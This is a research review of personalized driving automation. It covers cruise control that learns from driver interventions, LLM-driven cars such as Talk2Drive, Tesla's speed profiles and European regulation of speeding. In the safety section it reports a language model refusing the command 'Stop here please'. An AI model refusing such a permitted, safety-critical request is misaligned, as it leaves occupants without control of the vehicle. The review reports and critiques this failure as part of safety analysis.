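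### The order of the drives and what participants knew

Everyone used the standard system first, because the adaptive one learned from their interventions. People may therefore have preferred the adaptive system only because they were used to the simulator by then. Schwager thinks this effect was small, because participants had already completed five easy drives before rating the standard system and did only three more before rating the adaptive one. Customers would also use the two versions in this order.

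The timing of the drop in interventions supports the view that the adaptive system caused it. If drivers had gradually become bored or comfortable, they should have intervened less on their second drive with the standard system than on their first. Instead, they intervened slightly more, then much less as soon as they switched to the adaptive system. The satisfaction ratings can't be checked this way because drivers gave only one per system.

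The written briefing is a bigger problem. Participants did not know how the two systems differed, but the briefing described both as adaptive systems that "adjust themselves to your individual driving behavior", which was untrue of the standard one. Someone who corrected the standard system twice on the same curve and saw no change may have rated it lower for not adapting, which a customer with ordinary cruise control would not expect it to do. The briefing also included an instruction to override the car whenever its speed differed from what the driver wanted, so participants probably tolerated smaller differences than they would on the way to work.

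However, many participants never realised that the second system was learning. They thought the two systems had different fixed speeds, so their higher ratings can't have come from believing that the car had learned from them.

A control group would have dealt with both problems without making the sessions longer. Half of the participants could have continued with the standard system under the name "system B". If their satisfaction had also risen, the researchers could have subtracted that increase from the adaptive group's. A third group could have driven with a profile learned from another driver. Eleven participants complained that the standard system kept strictly to the speed limit and changed speed abruptly, so another driver's profile, or just a better standard setting, might have pleased them almost as much as their own profile.

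The simulator may matter less. Schwager describes a comparison by Himmels and colleagues (2025), in which separate groups of 31 people used a similar system on a real country road and in two versions of a BMW simulator. Drivers switched the system off at the same places in all three, and there was weak evidence that satisfaction ratings in the simpler simulator matched those on the road. Neither simulator reproduced the trust ratings from the road. A simulator can therefore give a reasonable idea of which of two systems people will like more, but it is a poor way to test whether fewer interventions would make them trust a car. The Porsche study did not cover trust or whether anyone would pay for the adaptive version.

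### Whether fewer interventions made drivers more satisfied

Satisfaction may have risen because people had less to do, or because the car drove at speeds they liked. The study was not designed to separate these explanations, but two details suggest the speeds mattered more.

First, participants gave each rating right after a drive on which they were not allowed to intervene. They had not corrected the car for several minutes, and its driving was fresh in their minds. This probably also widened the difference between the systems, because people using the standard one had just sat through a whole drive at speeds they had earlier been changing more than half of the time.

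The second is Schwager's estimate of how interventions and satisfaction are related in this study. It implies that someone who intervened all the time would be about 0.65 points less satisfied than someone who never did. Interventions fell by 32 percentage points, so this would explain a rise of

0.32 × 0.65 ≈ 0.2 points

The actual rise was 0.58. Even the strongest link within the 95% confidence interval would explain only about 0.45. For satisfaction with the car's speeds, the same calculation gives 0.2, compared with an actual rise of 1.08. These figures are rough because the link was not statistically significant and may not be causal. They also assume that the regression separates the effect of interventions from the overall difference between the two systems, which Schwager does not state explicitly.

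If the speeds are what matters, counting interventions underestimates what personalization can do.

### Unexplained behaviour and wrongly learned inputs

Fifteen participants said that the adaptive system drove better, describing it as smoother, more natural or more human. The most common criticism, made by twelve people, was that the system did not explain its behavior. The display might show a limit of 70 km/h and a set speed of 70 while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier drive. Eight people wanted an icon or a short text giving the reason. According to Schwager and colleagues, several of those who preferred the standard system overall gave the lack of explanation as their main reason, although they liked the adaptive system's speeds better.

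A car can therefore match its driver's wishes more closely and still become harder to trust. A driver who sees the car go faster than the number on the display can't easily tell a learned preference from a fault, and the safe response to a possible fault is to take over. Besides the icon, Schwager proposes telling drivers at the start of a trip that some speeds have changed, and explaining the feature when they first switch it on. These suggestions are sensible, but nobody has tested them. Frequent messages about learned speeds might irritate some drivers as much as the original speeds did.

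Four people intervened by accident, for instance by pushing the lever the wrong way, and the car learned those interventions too. They found them difficult and annoying to undo. The averaging rule partly explains why an error made with a pedal would linger. If a mistake takes the car from 80 to 90 km/h at some point on the route, and the driver corrects it to exactly 80 on the next drive, the new speed is 85, so the driver has to keep correcting it.

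Another five drivers found the adaptive system jerky. In the recordings, they had intervened abruptly and inconsistently, sometimes braking where they had accelerated on the previous drive, and the car had copied some of this behavior. Learning from interventions is difficult with such drivers because they dislike how the car drives after learning from them.

Schwager would address both problems by making the system adapt more slowly. The planned version would first classify the reason for each intervention, then wait to adapt until the driver had made the same correction at the same place on several drives. It could also combine several interventions into one new speed, or limit how much the speed can change in a single update. These measures would filter out accidental interventions, but they would also delay the benefit. Simulator participants felt a difference after one drive, whereas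 a commuter might have to make the same correction for a week before the car responded. The version Schwager recommends for customers therefore differs from the one that raised satisfaction in the study, and it still needs its own test, preferably on real roads.

### Learning how to follow and overtake

Two newer systems learn from interventions in traffic, which the Porsche study left out. Both have run on data from real cars, but no test has yet shown that people intervene less when they use either one.

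Oak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Personalized Car-Following Control With Online Parameter Adaptation*, worked on electric cars that keep their distance by regenerative braking, which slows the car by using its motor as a generator. The car aims for a gap of

gap = d + τ × v + b × c²

where *d* is a minimum distance, *v* is the car's speed and *c* is the difference in speed between it and the vehicle ahead. The two numbers that vary between drivers are *τ*, the time gap, and *b*, the extra room they want when the speeds differ. With *d* at 5 m and *τ* at 1.2 seconds, a car doing 25 m/s behind a vehicle at the same speed stays 35 m back. If the driver brakes and settles at 45 m, they seem to want a *τ* of 1.6.

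The system learns only when the driver's wish is fairly clear, which is when they hold the pedal steady after braking or let go of it after accelerating. It then adjusts *τ* if the difference in speed is small compared with the car's own speed, and *b* if the difference is large. Unlike the Porsche system, it learns during the drive and applies the result on every road.

In simulations, this greatly reduced interventions. But the driver was also simulated, so the result shows only that the method can find a preference that is stable and fits the formula. Real drivers may want a longer gap in rain or behind a lorry that blocks their view. Oak and colleagues also ran the system in a real vehicle and confirmed that it was fast enough for an ordinary control unit. One of them works for Hyundai, and a method that needs so little computing power would be cheap to put into production cars.

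Xu and colleagues trained a model on one driver's accelerator overrides on a French motorway, and their analysis went slightly beyond predicting those overrides. On one trip, the driver could not override the cruise control. The researchers selected overtakes from that trip that began in situations where the driver usually did override, with the car well below its target speed and close behind a slower vehicle. They then calculated how the model would have accelerated.

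The model gained about as much speed as the driver did when overriding, and more than the standard cruise control. It also accelerated less sharply than the driver because it started earlier. This is plausible, since a driver who waits to see what the cruise control will do then has to accelerate harder to catch up. Starting earlier might remove the driver's reason to override and make the ride smoother than the driver's own correction would.

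However, the driver has not felt any of these accelerations. The car may start to speed up before the driver is ready to change lanes, and the driver might then brake. The standard system responds late, but it leaves the timing to the driver. Xu and colleagues are running a simulator study that should show whether people accept an acceleration they did not ask for or override it by braking.

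## Road tests of cars that take spoken instructions

The Porsche commuters dictated their reasons for intervening to a phone, but this did not change how the car drove. In some newer systems, a language model adjusts the car's driving when drivers speak to it in ordinary language. In tests at Purdue University, people took over from such cars much less often than from cars that did not respond to speech or responded only to keywords. But the tests were small, with short trips, and much of the reduction probably came from the car responding at all rather than from learning what each driver liked. Most of the later systems have run only in simulation or on recorded scenes.

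### How Talk2Drive works

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, describe Talk2Drive, which they installed in a Lexus with electronically controlled pedals and steering. It works in five steps:

1. The driver says "command" and then an instruction, such as "Could you drive more conservatively?" Speech recognition software called Whisper turns this into text.
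2. The system adds a description of the situation in plain sentences, including the speed limit, the weather and the speed of the vehicle ahead. It also adds some worked examples and a record of the driver's earlier commands.
3. GPT-4, running on a remote server, writes a short program that sets the car's target speed and adjusts its steering.
4. The car checks the program and runs it. Ordinary automated-driving software then drives with the new settings.
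5. After the trip, the driver says "evaluate" and comments on the result. The car stores the command, the program and the comment for later trips.

The steering settings control how far ahead on its path the car aims. If the aiming point is at a distance *d* and an angle *α* from the car's heading, the car follows an arc with

curvature = 2 × sin(α) / d

For the same angle, aiming twice as far ahead halves the curvature, so the car steers more gently.

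In one example of the memory, a driver says they are on the way to urgent care and comments afterwards that the car went a little too fast. The next time the driver says something similar, GPT-4 receives that comment and should choose a lower speed. If a driver's comments conflict, the latest one takes priority. Because the driver explains the problem, the car does not have to infer why they were dissatisfied, as it would when learning from pedal presses.

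The car rejects any program that sets a speed above the limit. This is sensible, but it rules out much of what the Porsche commuters wanted. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) cites a study in which passengers negotiating with an automated vehicle could give favourable ratings and still try to get around its refusal to speed.

### The first test in a parking lot

*Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the first results, from a loop of about 300 m in a parking lot. The speed limit was 15 km/h, so a lap took at least 72 seconds. In the baseline condition, the car drove at a default speed and people took over if they found it too fast or too slow. With Talk2Drive, they told the car what they wanted and took over if the new speed was still unsatisfactory. The takeover rate is the share of trials with at least one takeover.

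| Driver type | Default speed | Talk2Drive without memory | Talk2Drive with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Conservative | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The 2024 version of the work gives the same rates with and without memory for three individual drivers, so each "type" was probably one person. Neither version gives the number of trials. A rate of 0.07 requires at least 14 trials and most simply means one takeover in 14 or 15. The smallest counts that fit each rate in the last two columns add up to 6 takeovers in 27 trials without memory and 4 in 37 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3). More trials would make the evidence stronger, but it would still come from three people.

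The default speed also seems to have been too low. GPT-4 raised the speed by 23 to 36% in response to the moderate driver's commands and by 62 to 97% in response to the aggressive driver's. A higher default would probably have satisfied both drivers without a language model.

Cui and colleagues also compared four language models. All four produced code that ran every time, but code that runs can still do the wrong thing. For one of the moderate driver's indirect commands, GPT-3.5 Turbo slowed the car by 38.5%, while the other three sped it up by about 36%.

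### The larger field test

*LLM4AD*, a later overview by Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), reports that the main field test had seven participants, with an average age of 27. They used the car on the highway and intersection of a closed proving ground, and in the parking lot. Each person had to give spoken commands, which the researchers sorted into direct commands ("Drive as fast as you can"), strong hints ("You are driving too conservatively") and mild hints ("I feel a bit motion-sick right now"). The baseline this time was a set of rules triggered by keywords such as "accelerate" or "left".

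| Place | Type of command | Keyword rules | Talk2Drive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Direct | 0.33 | 0.07 | 78.8% |
| Highway | Strong hint | 0.63 | 0.20 | 68.3% |
| Highway | Mild hint | 0.77 | 0.31 | 59.7% |
| Intersection | Direct | 0.33 | 0.11 | 66.7% |
| Intersection | Strong hint | 0.71 | 0.29 | 59.2% |
| Intersection | Mild hint | 0.48 | 0.21 | 56.3% |
| Parking lot | Direct | 0.07 | 0 | 100% |
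| Parking lot | Strong hint | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| Parking lot | Mild hint | 0.67 | 0.24 | 64.2% |

The takeover rate fell in all nine rows, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The individual percentages are much less reliable, because Cui and colleagues again do not give the number of trials. The first 100% reduction may mean that takeovers fell from one in 14 or 15 trials to none. Even if Talk2Drive had no takeovers in 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would reach 22%.

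Keyword rules are also a weak baseline for indirect requests. A driver who mentions motion sickness has not used any of the keywords, so the car does not change how it drives. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 understands indirect requests better than a word list does, but they provide little evidence about how a well-tuned standard car would have compared.

Fewer takeovers did not always mean a larger safety margin. When participants wanted the car not to yield at the intersection, the car's time-to-collision was 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds for human drivers. Both are below the 1.5-second safety threshold that Cui and colleagues use.

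### A vision-language model in the car

In a follow-up, *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024), Cui, Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with a model small enough to run on the car's own computer, without an internet connection. The model receives a camera image as well as the spoken instruction. For memory, the system searches the driver's earlier instructions for those most similar to the new one and gives the model the comments that followed them.

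The model outputs six numbers. Three affect steering, and the other three determine how strongly the car reacts when its speed differs from the target:

acceleration = P × speed error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

If the car is 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) below its target, the first term gives an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² with *P* at 0.3 and 1.4 m/s² with *P* at 0.5. The model can therefore change *P* to make the car reach the same speed more briskly or gently. Changing *P* is closer to adjusting driving style than setting a new target speed is, and some of the Porsche drivers had asked for gentler speed changes.

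Seven people aged 23 to 30 tested the system on a track. The car accelerated to 50 km/h behind another vehicle, changed lanes to overtake, and turned left at 30 km/h. Participants were to give at least five instructions for each manoeuvre, and they made two trips for each instruction, one with the new system and one with the car's default settings. This design implies at least 105 pairs of trips, and the published percentages fit exactly that number:

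| Type of instruction | Default settings | On-board model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 71.4% |
| Moderately direct | 4 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 50% |
| Indirect | 13 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 76.9% |
| All | 24 of 105 | 7 of 105 | 71% |

The headline reduction of 76.9% is a fall from 13 takeovers to 3. The overall fall from 24 to 7 is stronger evidence, because it would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.003) even if no instruction led to a takeover on both of its trips. This calculation treats the 105 pairs of trips as independent, although each person contributed about 15 of them.

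When the researchers tested the model's memory, the takeover rates were consistent with 20 takeovers in 45 trips with the default settings, 11 with the model alone and 3 with the model and its memory. This is better evidence that memory helps than the parking-lot test provides, but again only three people took part.

Cui and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 5 after each trip. They report higher trust in the new system, mainly in lane changes and left turns. The separate rating is an improvement on the Talk2Drive test, where they used the takeover rate as a measure of trust. But each rating covers trust after a single short trip, and neither test followed people to see whether they would keep using such a car.

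### Speaking instead of taking over

In the on-board test, the default car did not respond to instructions. Someone who asks the car to hurry and feels no change has an obvious reason to take over, and would not have that reason if nobody had invited them to speak. Cui and colleagues did not tell participants which system was driving, but many could probably guess from whether the car reacted. Guessing may have affected both the takeovers and the trust ratings.

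A better comparison would be a car with buttons for "faster", "slower" and "smoother". If people took over from that car just as rarely, the benefit would come from having any easy way to change the car's behaviour. To test whether learning contributes, researchers could give some participants a car whose memory contains another person's comments.

The instructions may also not have reflected real wishes, because every participant had to give them and few people are in a hurry on a test track. Someone who says "I'm really in a hurry now" because the experiment requires a sentence may be satisfied with any noticeable acceleration, while a commuter who is actually late might not be. A safety driver sat behind the wheel throughout, ready to take over, which may have made participants more relaxed about letting the car continue.

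The takeover rate can also fall while drivers correct the car just as often. Suppose a driver who corrects a car by pedal 30 times an hour switches to a voice system, then gives 25 spoken commands and presses a pedal 5 times an hour. Takeovers have fallen by 83%, but the driver still makes 30 corrections an hour, and a sentence may take more effort than a pedal press. Only the memory can reduce the total, so a fair test should count spoken commands as interventions too.

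Spoken instructions also take effect slowly. After the driver finished speaking, Talk2Drive needed about 0.3 seconds to recognise the words and 1.6 seconds to produce a program. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 50 m in that time. This delay is acceptable for a general request to drive more gently, but a driver who dislikes the speed in a particular curve will get a faster result by using the accelerator.

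Feng argues that the car's memory should be tested over repeated use, comparing a lasting memory, a record of recent events only, and no memory. Preferences change, and a software update may change what the car can do. An old comment about braking too late could make the car drive worse if the manufacturer has since fixed the brakes. Feng also warns against confusing a remembered preference with the driver's present condition. Someone who likes assertive driving may still be too distracted to take over.

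### Newer systems, mostly in simulation

Most work from 2026 uses models that plan a path directly from camera images and text. These models may be more flexible than Talk2Drive, which can only adjust a few settings, but they have been tested less with people. *Vega* (2026) trained a model on about 100,000 scenes with instructions, and the model can plan different paths for the same scene. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) showed that passengers' instructions change the paths a model plans for recorded scenes. The results depended on how clearly the instruction was phrased, and nobody rode in a car that followed these plans.

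*Drive My Way* combines instructions with a learned profile of each driver's habits. In simulation, it adapted better to instructions about style, and people could recognise individual drivers' styles in its driving. However, they did not drive with it on a road, and recognising a style does not mean they would want the car to use it.

The Purdue group has put one newer model into a real vehicle. Cui and colleagues report that in parking tests it responded within about a third of a second, chose parking spaces successfully 95% of the time and followed driving instructions 86% of the time. These success rates do not show how often a driver would have taken over.

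In June 2026, Bi, Zhao and colleagues tried a more controlled approach in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*. A language model classifies each command as aggressive, normal or conservative, and the software then uses a set of planning parameters for that style. The researchers found these sets by simulating lane changes with many different parameters and sorting 425 valid ones into three groups. Each style has three levels of intensity.

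The styles differed clearly in simulated motorway traffic, where an average lane change took 2.5 to 3.7 seconds in the aggressive style and 5.2 to 6.2 seconds in the conservative one. But the aggressive levels seem to be reversed. Bi and colleagues define level 3 as the strongest, yet it produced the slowest and gentlest of the aggressive lane changes.

Interpreting commands was harder than carrying them out. Seven language models correctly classified an average of 71.8% of 80 implicit commands, and 82.0% when the prompt included similar examples. No drivers took part, and Bi and colleagues leave the question of whether people agree with the styles to future work.

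A car can also drive well without following instructions. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave models two opposite instructions in the same simulated scene, such as turning left and going straight, when both were possible. A car that always turns left follows half of these instructions but never both in a pair. In 93.2% of successful runs across the main systems tested, the model did not also succeed with the opposite instruction. In reconstructed real scenes, one model never crashed or left the road but failed every pair.

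A car that accelerated at any remark would often seem to understand drivers who mostly want more speed, as the Porsche commuters did. Talk2Drive did better, because GPT-4 sped up for the aggressive driver and slowed down for the conservative one. A paired test with real passengers would show how reliably it makes both adjustments for the same person in the same place.

### Delays and misunderstood commands

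Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examined the safety of Talk2Drive by running its published code with four language models. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each model, with the memory off and no car attached. The delays, in seconds from speech to action, were:

| Model | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 |
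| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 (model alone) | 105.1 |

A car at 100 km/h would travel 2.9 km during the longest delay. By then, carrying out a command to change lanes could be dangerous, even if the model had understood it correctly. Feakins and colleagues consider models unsuitable for this task if they reason at length before answering.

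Some of the responses were also wrong or risky. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. In response to "Please speed up", all four models chose to change lanes to the left, as the keyword rules did. When told that the vehicle in front was "weird", three models chose to change lanes to the right.

Speech recognition also introduced errors. In one run, Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a change to the left. In another, Whisper transcribed an English sentence in Welsh. Feakins and colleagues spoke the commands again for each model, so differences in Whisper's transcripts may explain some of the differences between models. The researchers present these failures as proof that such errors can happen and do not estimate how often they would.

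Talk2Drive's checks would catch only some of these problems. They block invalid code and impossible or illegal settings, but code that changes lanes to the wrong side can still be valid. If the model refuses a request, there is no program to run, so the car keeps driving as before. That is safe after a badly worded request for more speed, but not after a request to stop.

Feakins and colleagues propose choosing and testing models specifically for driving, adding guardrails and a monitor that checks the output, and choosing models and hardware to control delays. They consider the existing versions of these measures incomplete. Simpler safeguards would also help. The keyword rules handled "Stop here please" correctly, so a fixed rule could handle such commands without a language model. Commands could expire after a few seconds, and the car could ask for confirmation before changing lanes, although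 frequent questions would annoy drivers.

The Purdue group's overview describes a remote language model as "entirely unsuitable" for emergency braking or avoiding collisions because of the delay. In its design, the model only changes settings, and conventional software on board controls the car. This keeps a slow answer from delaying an emergency response, but the car could still make a lane change late or on a misinterpreted instruction.

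## Driving styles offered in cars on sale, and their safety limits

Many cars let the driver choose a following distance, and Tesla also sells named driving styles that change how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes. There seem to be no published field data on whether such settings reduce takeovers. The faster styles can take the car above the speed limit, which has caused disputes with regulators. A system that learned what many drivers want might also exceed the limit. Regulators and researchers also worry that drivers who rarely have to step in will stop paying attention.

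### Named profiles and speed offsets

Tesla's Full Self-Driving also once had a following-distance setting. According to Singh's *Tesla to Add New ‘Hurry’ Mode to FSD Driving Profiles*, Tesla replaced it in 2021 with driving modes that each combined a following distance with a more relaxed or aggressive way of manoeuvring. In the early Average and Assertive modes, the car could also make illegal rolling stops. However, InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* described the difference between the modes as not very apparent in normal driving.

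There are now five profiles, which Tesla defines in its manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*:

| Profile | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives at or below the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than in Hurry, with more lane changes |

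The car's speed depends on the profile, the speed limit, surrounding vehicles and past data from other Teslas.

Until late 2025, Tesla drivers could use a scroll wheel to set how far above the speed limit the car might go. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, Tesla then made the wheel switch between profiles and gave the more assertive ones a higher maximum speed. This is simpler, but it ties speed to lane changes. A driver who wants to go 5 km/h faster and stay in the same lane may have to accept a car that overtakes more. Many of the Porsche commuters would have had a similar problem, since they wanted higher speeds but gentler acceleration and braking.

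The available profiles also vary by country. The Driven found four in Australia in June 2026, from Sloth to Hurry. Drivers in Europe have no profiles, but the European edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes two other settings they can use. Speed Offset sets the maximum speed a fixed percentage above the detected speed limit. Contextual Max Speed lets the car adjust the maximum according to what its cameras see.

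Speed Offset still applies after the next speed-limit sign, so it could have saved the Porsche commuters many lever movements. But it changes only the maximum speed, and the car may drive more slowly than that, so a driver who finds the car too slow in a roundabout would still have to press the accelerator.

### Whether cars on sale learn from interventions

A Tesla saves each driver's selected driving profile and uses it again on the next trip. It also saves whether the driver chose to park or pull over at a particular destination, and does the same there next time. Drivers make these choices explicitly, and Tesla's manual describes no way for the car to learn a driver's preferences from pedal presses or takeovers.

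Porsche's production cruise control does not learn from drivers' corrections either. In 2019, Hyundai announced a cruise control that learns following distance and acceleration from the owner's manual driving, not from corrections. Another manufacturer may sell a system that learns from corrections.

### Whether the settings reduce takeovers

Tesla has the data to answer this question but has not published an answer. *Article 39*, Tesla's safety evidence for European regulators, reports nearly 2 billion miles of driving with Full Self-Driving in 2025. Tesla's fleet studies divide this driving by road type, time period and whether the system or the driver was in control, but not by profile.

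Tesla reports that in tests on fixed routes in six European cities, safety drivers took over in 74 of 6,974 roundabouts, or about 1%. The Porsche commuters, by contrast, pressed the accelerator on 66% of their drives through roundabouts. The systems are very different, and so are the definitions of a takeover. Tesla's trained drivers were to take over only to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation, so a roundabout taken at a safe but irritating speed counted as a success.

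The closest thing to field evidence on profiles is a review in The Driven. The reviewer used the new Australian version for five days and completed more than half of all journeys without touching a control, and credited this to the new profiles and better behaviour at the start and end of trips. One person's experience over five days cannot show how much the profiles contributed, especially because the rest of the software changed at the same time.

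Comparing drivers who choose Hurry with drivers who choose Chill would not show whether the profiles reduce takeovers, because impatient people may choose Hurry and still take over more often than anyone else. Tesla could instead randomly assign new customers a starting profile, perhaps Sloth or Chill, and count how often each group takes over in the first month.

Pressing the accelerator less often could make driving safer in one respect. Tesla warns European drivers that while they press the accelerator, the system may not brake for obstacles, may leave its lane in a bend and may ignore traffic signs. If the car takes a bend at the speed the driver wants, the driver doesn't need to press the accelerator and all of the system's functions keep working, but this is an advantage only if that speed is safe.

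### Learning to exceed the speed limit

The Porsche commuters often wanted to exceed the speed limit, so a system that learned from drivers like them would have to either speed or ignore much of what they wanted.

Suppose that a driver accelerates to 115 km/h whenever the car does 100 on a road with a limit of 100, and tolerates a difference of up to 3 km/h. With the Porsche algorithm's averaging rule, and leaving out its smoothing, the car would learn as follows:

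| Updates | No cap | Cap at 10% above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 1 | 107.5 km/h | 107.5 km/h |
| 2 | 111.3 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 3 | 113.1 km/h | 110 km/h |

Without a cap, the driver stops intervening after the third update, and the car drives 13 km/h over the speed limit every day. The cap keeps the car 5 km/h below the speed the driver wants, so the driver keeps intervening. A manufacturer that judged personalization only by the number of interventions would therefore prefer the uncapped version, even though it exceeds the speed limit by more.

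A system can also learn to speed from drivers other than its owner. Tesla trains Full Self-Driving to imitate good human drivers, and the car uses other Teslas' past driving to help decide its speed. If most of those drivers exceeded the limit on some road, the car might too, unless Tesla corrects for it. Personalization would add individual differences to any speeding the system may have already learned.

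### The US response to Mad Max

According to *Feds probe Tesla about its “Mad Max” mode*, Tesla advertised Mad Max as a mode for people who are running late and promised that it would drive through traffic "at an incredible pace". This preference is real, since one driver in the earlier Delft interviews took over because they were running late.

In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about its Mad Max mode after drivers reported on social media that cars using it could exceed the speed limit. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the agency also said the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. That investigation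 concerns the system in general, so the figures do not show that faster profiles cause more crashes. Mad Max was still in Tesla's manual in 2026.

### UN Regulation 171 and the European response

European authorities approve systems like Tesla's under UN Regulation 171, which covers "driver control assistance systems". Full Self-Driving did not meet it, so Tesla applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's approval rules, which allows new technology if it is at least as safe. The requests show some of what the regulation restricts. Tesla wanted the car to be able to:

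- start manoeuvres itself without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, both on and off highways, if it can monitor them visually
- start a manoeuvre even if the driver seems distracted or has just received a warning
- corner harder than the regulation allows
- exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic.

The speed exemption concerns speeds the car chooses. None of the requests mentions the offset a driver chooses, which suggests that the regulation treats the two differently. A learned preference would be hard to classify because the car would choose the speed, but based on what the driver had done before.

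Tesla supports the speed exemption with 708 randomly selected European cases in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. In 99.9% of cases, it drove no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby, which is an easy test to pass. This is good evidence that the car rarely drives faster than everyone around it, but it does not show that speeding with the traffic is as safe as keeping to the limit.

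The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026. By June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had also allowed it, according to GoAuto (2026). Traficom, the Finnish regulator, describes the speed exemption more narrowly than Tesla does, saying that the car may adapt to other traffic when the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. An Estonian official acknowledged the concern about speeding but said that drivers remain responsible.

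Sweden's transport authority, by contrast, recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla disables the ability to exceed the speed limit, according to a letter obtained by Reuters and reported in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). It objected to Speed Offset, the setting the driver controls, according to B.T.'s *Svensk myndighed er skeptisk over for Teslas førersystem* (2026). It argued that letting automated systems routinely exceed the limit could undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits of automation, according to a Chinese account of the letter, 环球网's *瑞典交通局反对特斯拉FSD欧洲推广，因系统允许超速* (2026).

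In November, Tesla reduced the most that the system can exceed the limit in Europe from 50% to 10%. RDW approved the change at Tesla's request, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The difference is large because braking distance grows with the square of speed:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h, 17 m from 55 km/h (the most the new cap allows in a 50 km/h zone) and 31 m from 75 km/h (the most the old cap allowed). These figures exclude the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

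The new cap still allows some speeding, so it does not meet Sweden's demand. EU countries may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December 2026, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads.

### Whether fewer takeovers mean less attention

Even a personalized car that never exceeded the limit could be dangerous, because a driver who rarely needs to correct it may look away and miss a red light or parked lorry that the system cannot handle. Correcting the speed every couple of minutes makes the driver watch the road, at least at those moments.

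*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers about how their driving had changed. One driver was alarmed at having no memory of stopping at a traffic light with adaptive cruise control on. The car had stopped because the vehicle ahead did. On other occasions there was no vehicle ahead, and the driver had to brake suddenly on noticing the red light. The same driver turned the system on when tired, expecting it to react faster, but admitted that driving tired was a bad idea.

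Another participant normally drove 10 km/h below the limit but set the cruise control to the limit. For this person, the system changed the speed they were willing to drive. A car that learned from how people use it could therefore learn a preference it had helped create.

These interviews show how over-reliance can happen but don't measure how often it does. Many of the examples concern parking cameras and warnings, and the drivers described their own behaviour from memory. Earlier experiments that Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios review had mixed results. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) found that people using adaptive cruise control paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly to hazards. Vollrath and colleagues (2011) also found delayed reactions, but no increase in activities other than driving, and Piccinini and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in speed or following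 distance.

In a July 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, according to Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026). Two thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The brake manufacturer Brembo paid for the survey, which measured professional opinion rather than crashes.

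None of this evidence compares a personalized car with a standard one, so the effect of removing only the voluntary takeovers is unknown. It probably depends on how many mandatory ones remain. Even without voluntary takeovers, drivers on the Porsche commutes would have had to intervene about every four minutes, which leaves little time to stop paying attention to the road. If a system needs help only once in several hours, correcting its driving style may be almost all the driver does. Still, making the car annoying would be a poor way to keep drivers alert, since they might switch the system off or correct it without looking any further ahead.

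Researchers could test this objection in a simulator. People would use either a personalized or a standard car for several days, and then the car would fail to respond to a stopped vehicle. The objection would be right if the personalized group looked at the road less or braked later than the standard group.

### Monitoring, caps and explanations

In response to this concern, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* credits "continuous and strict monitoring" of drivers with making the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. A camera in the cabin checks whether the driver is looking at the road, and the car gives increasingly urgent warnings if not. A driver who ignores several warnings loses access to the system for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. After five strikeouts, access is suspended for a week.

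Taking over does not count against the driver, which is sensible because a penalty could make people hesitate when they need to brake. But the suspension rule is fairly lenient. Tesla forgives a strikeout after three and a half days without another, so a driver who gets one every four days will never reach the five that lead to suspension.

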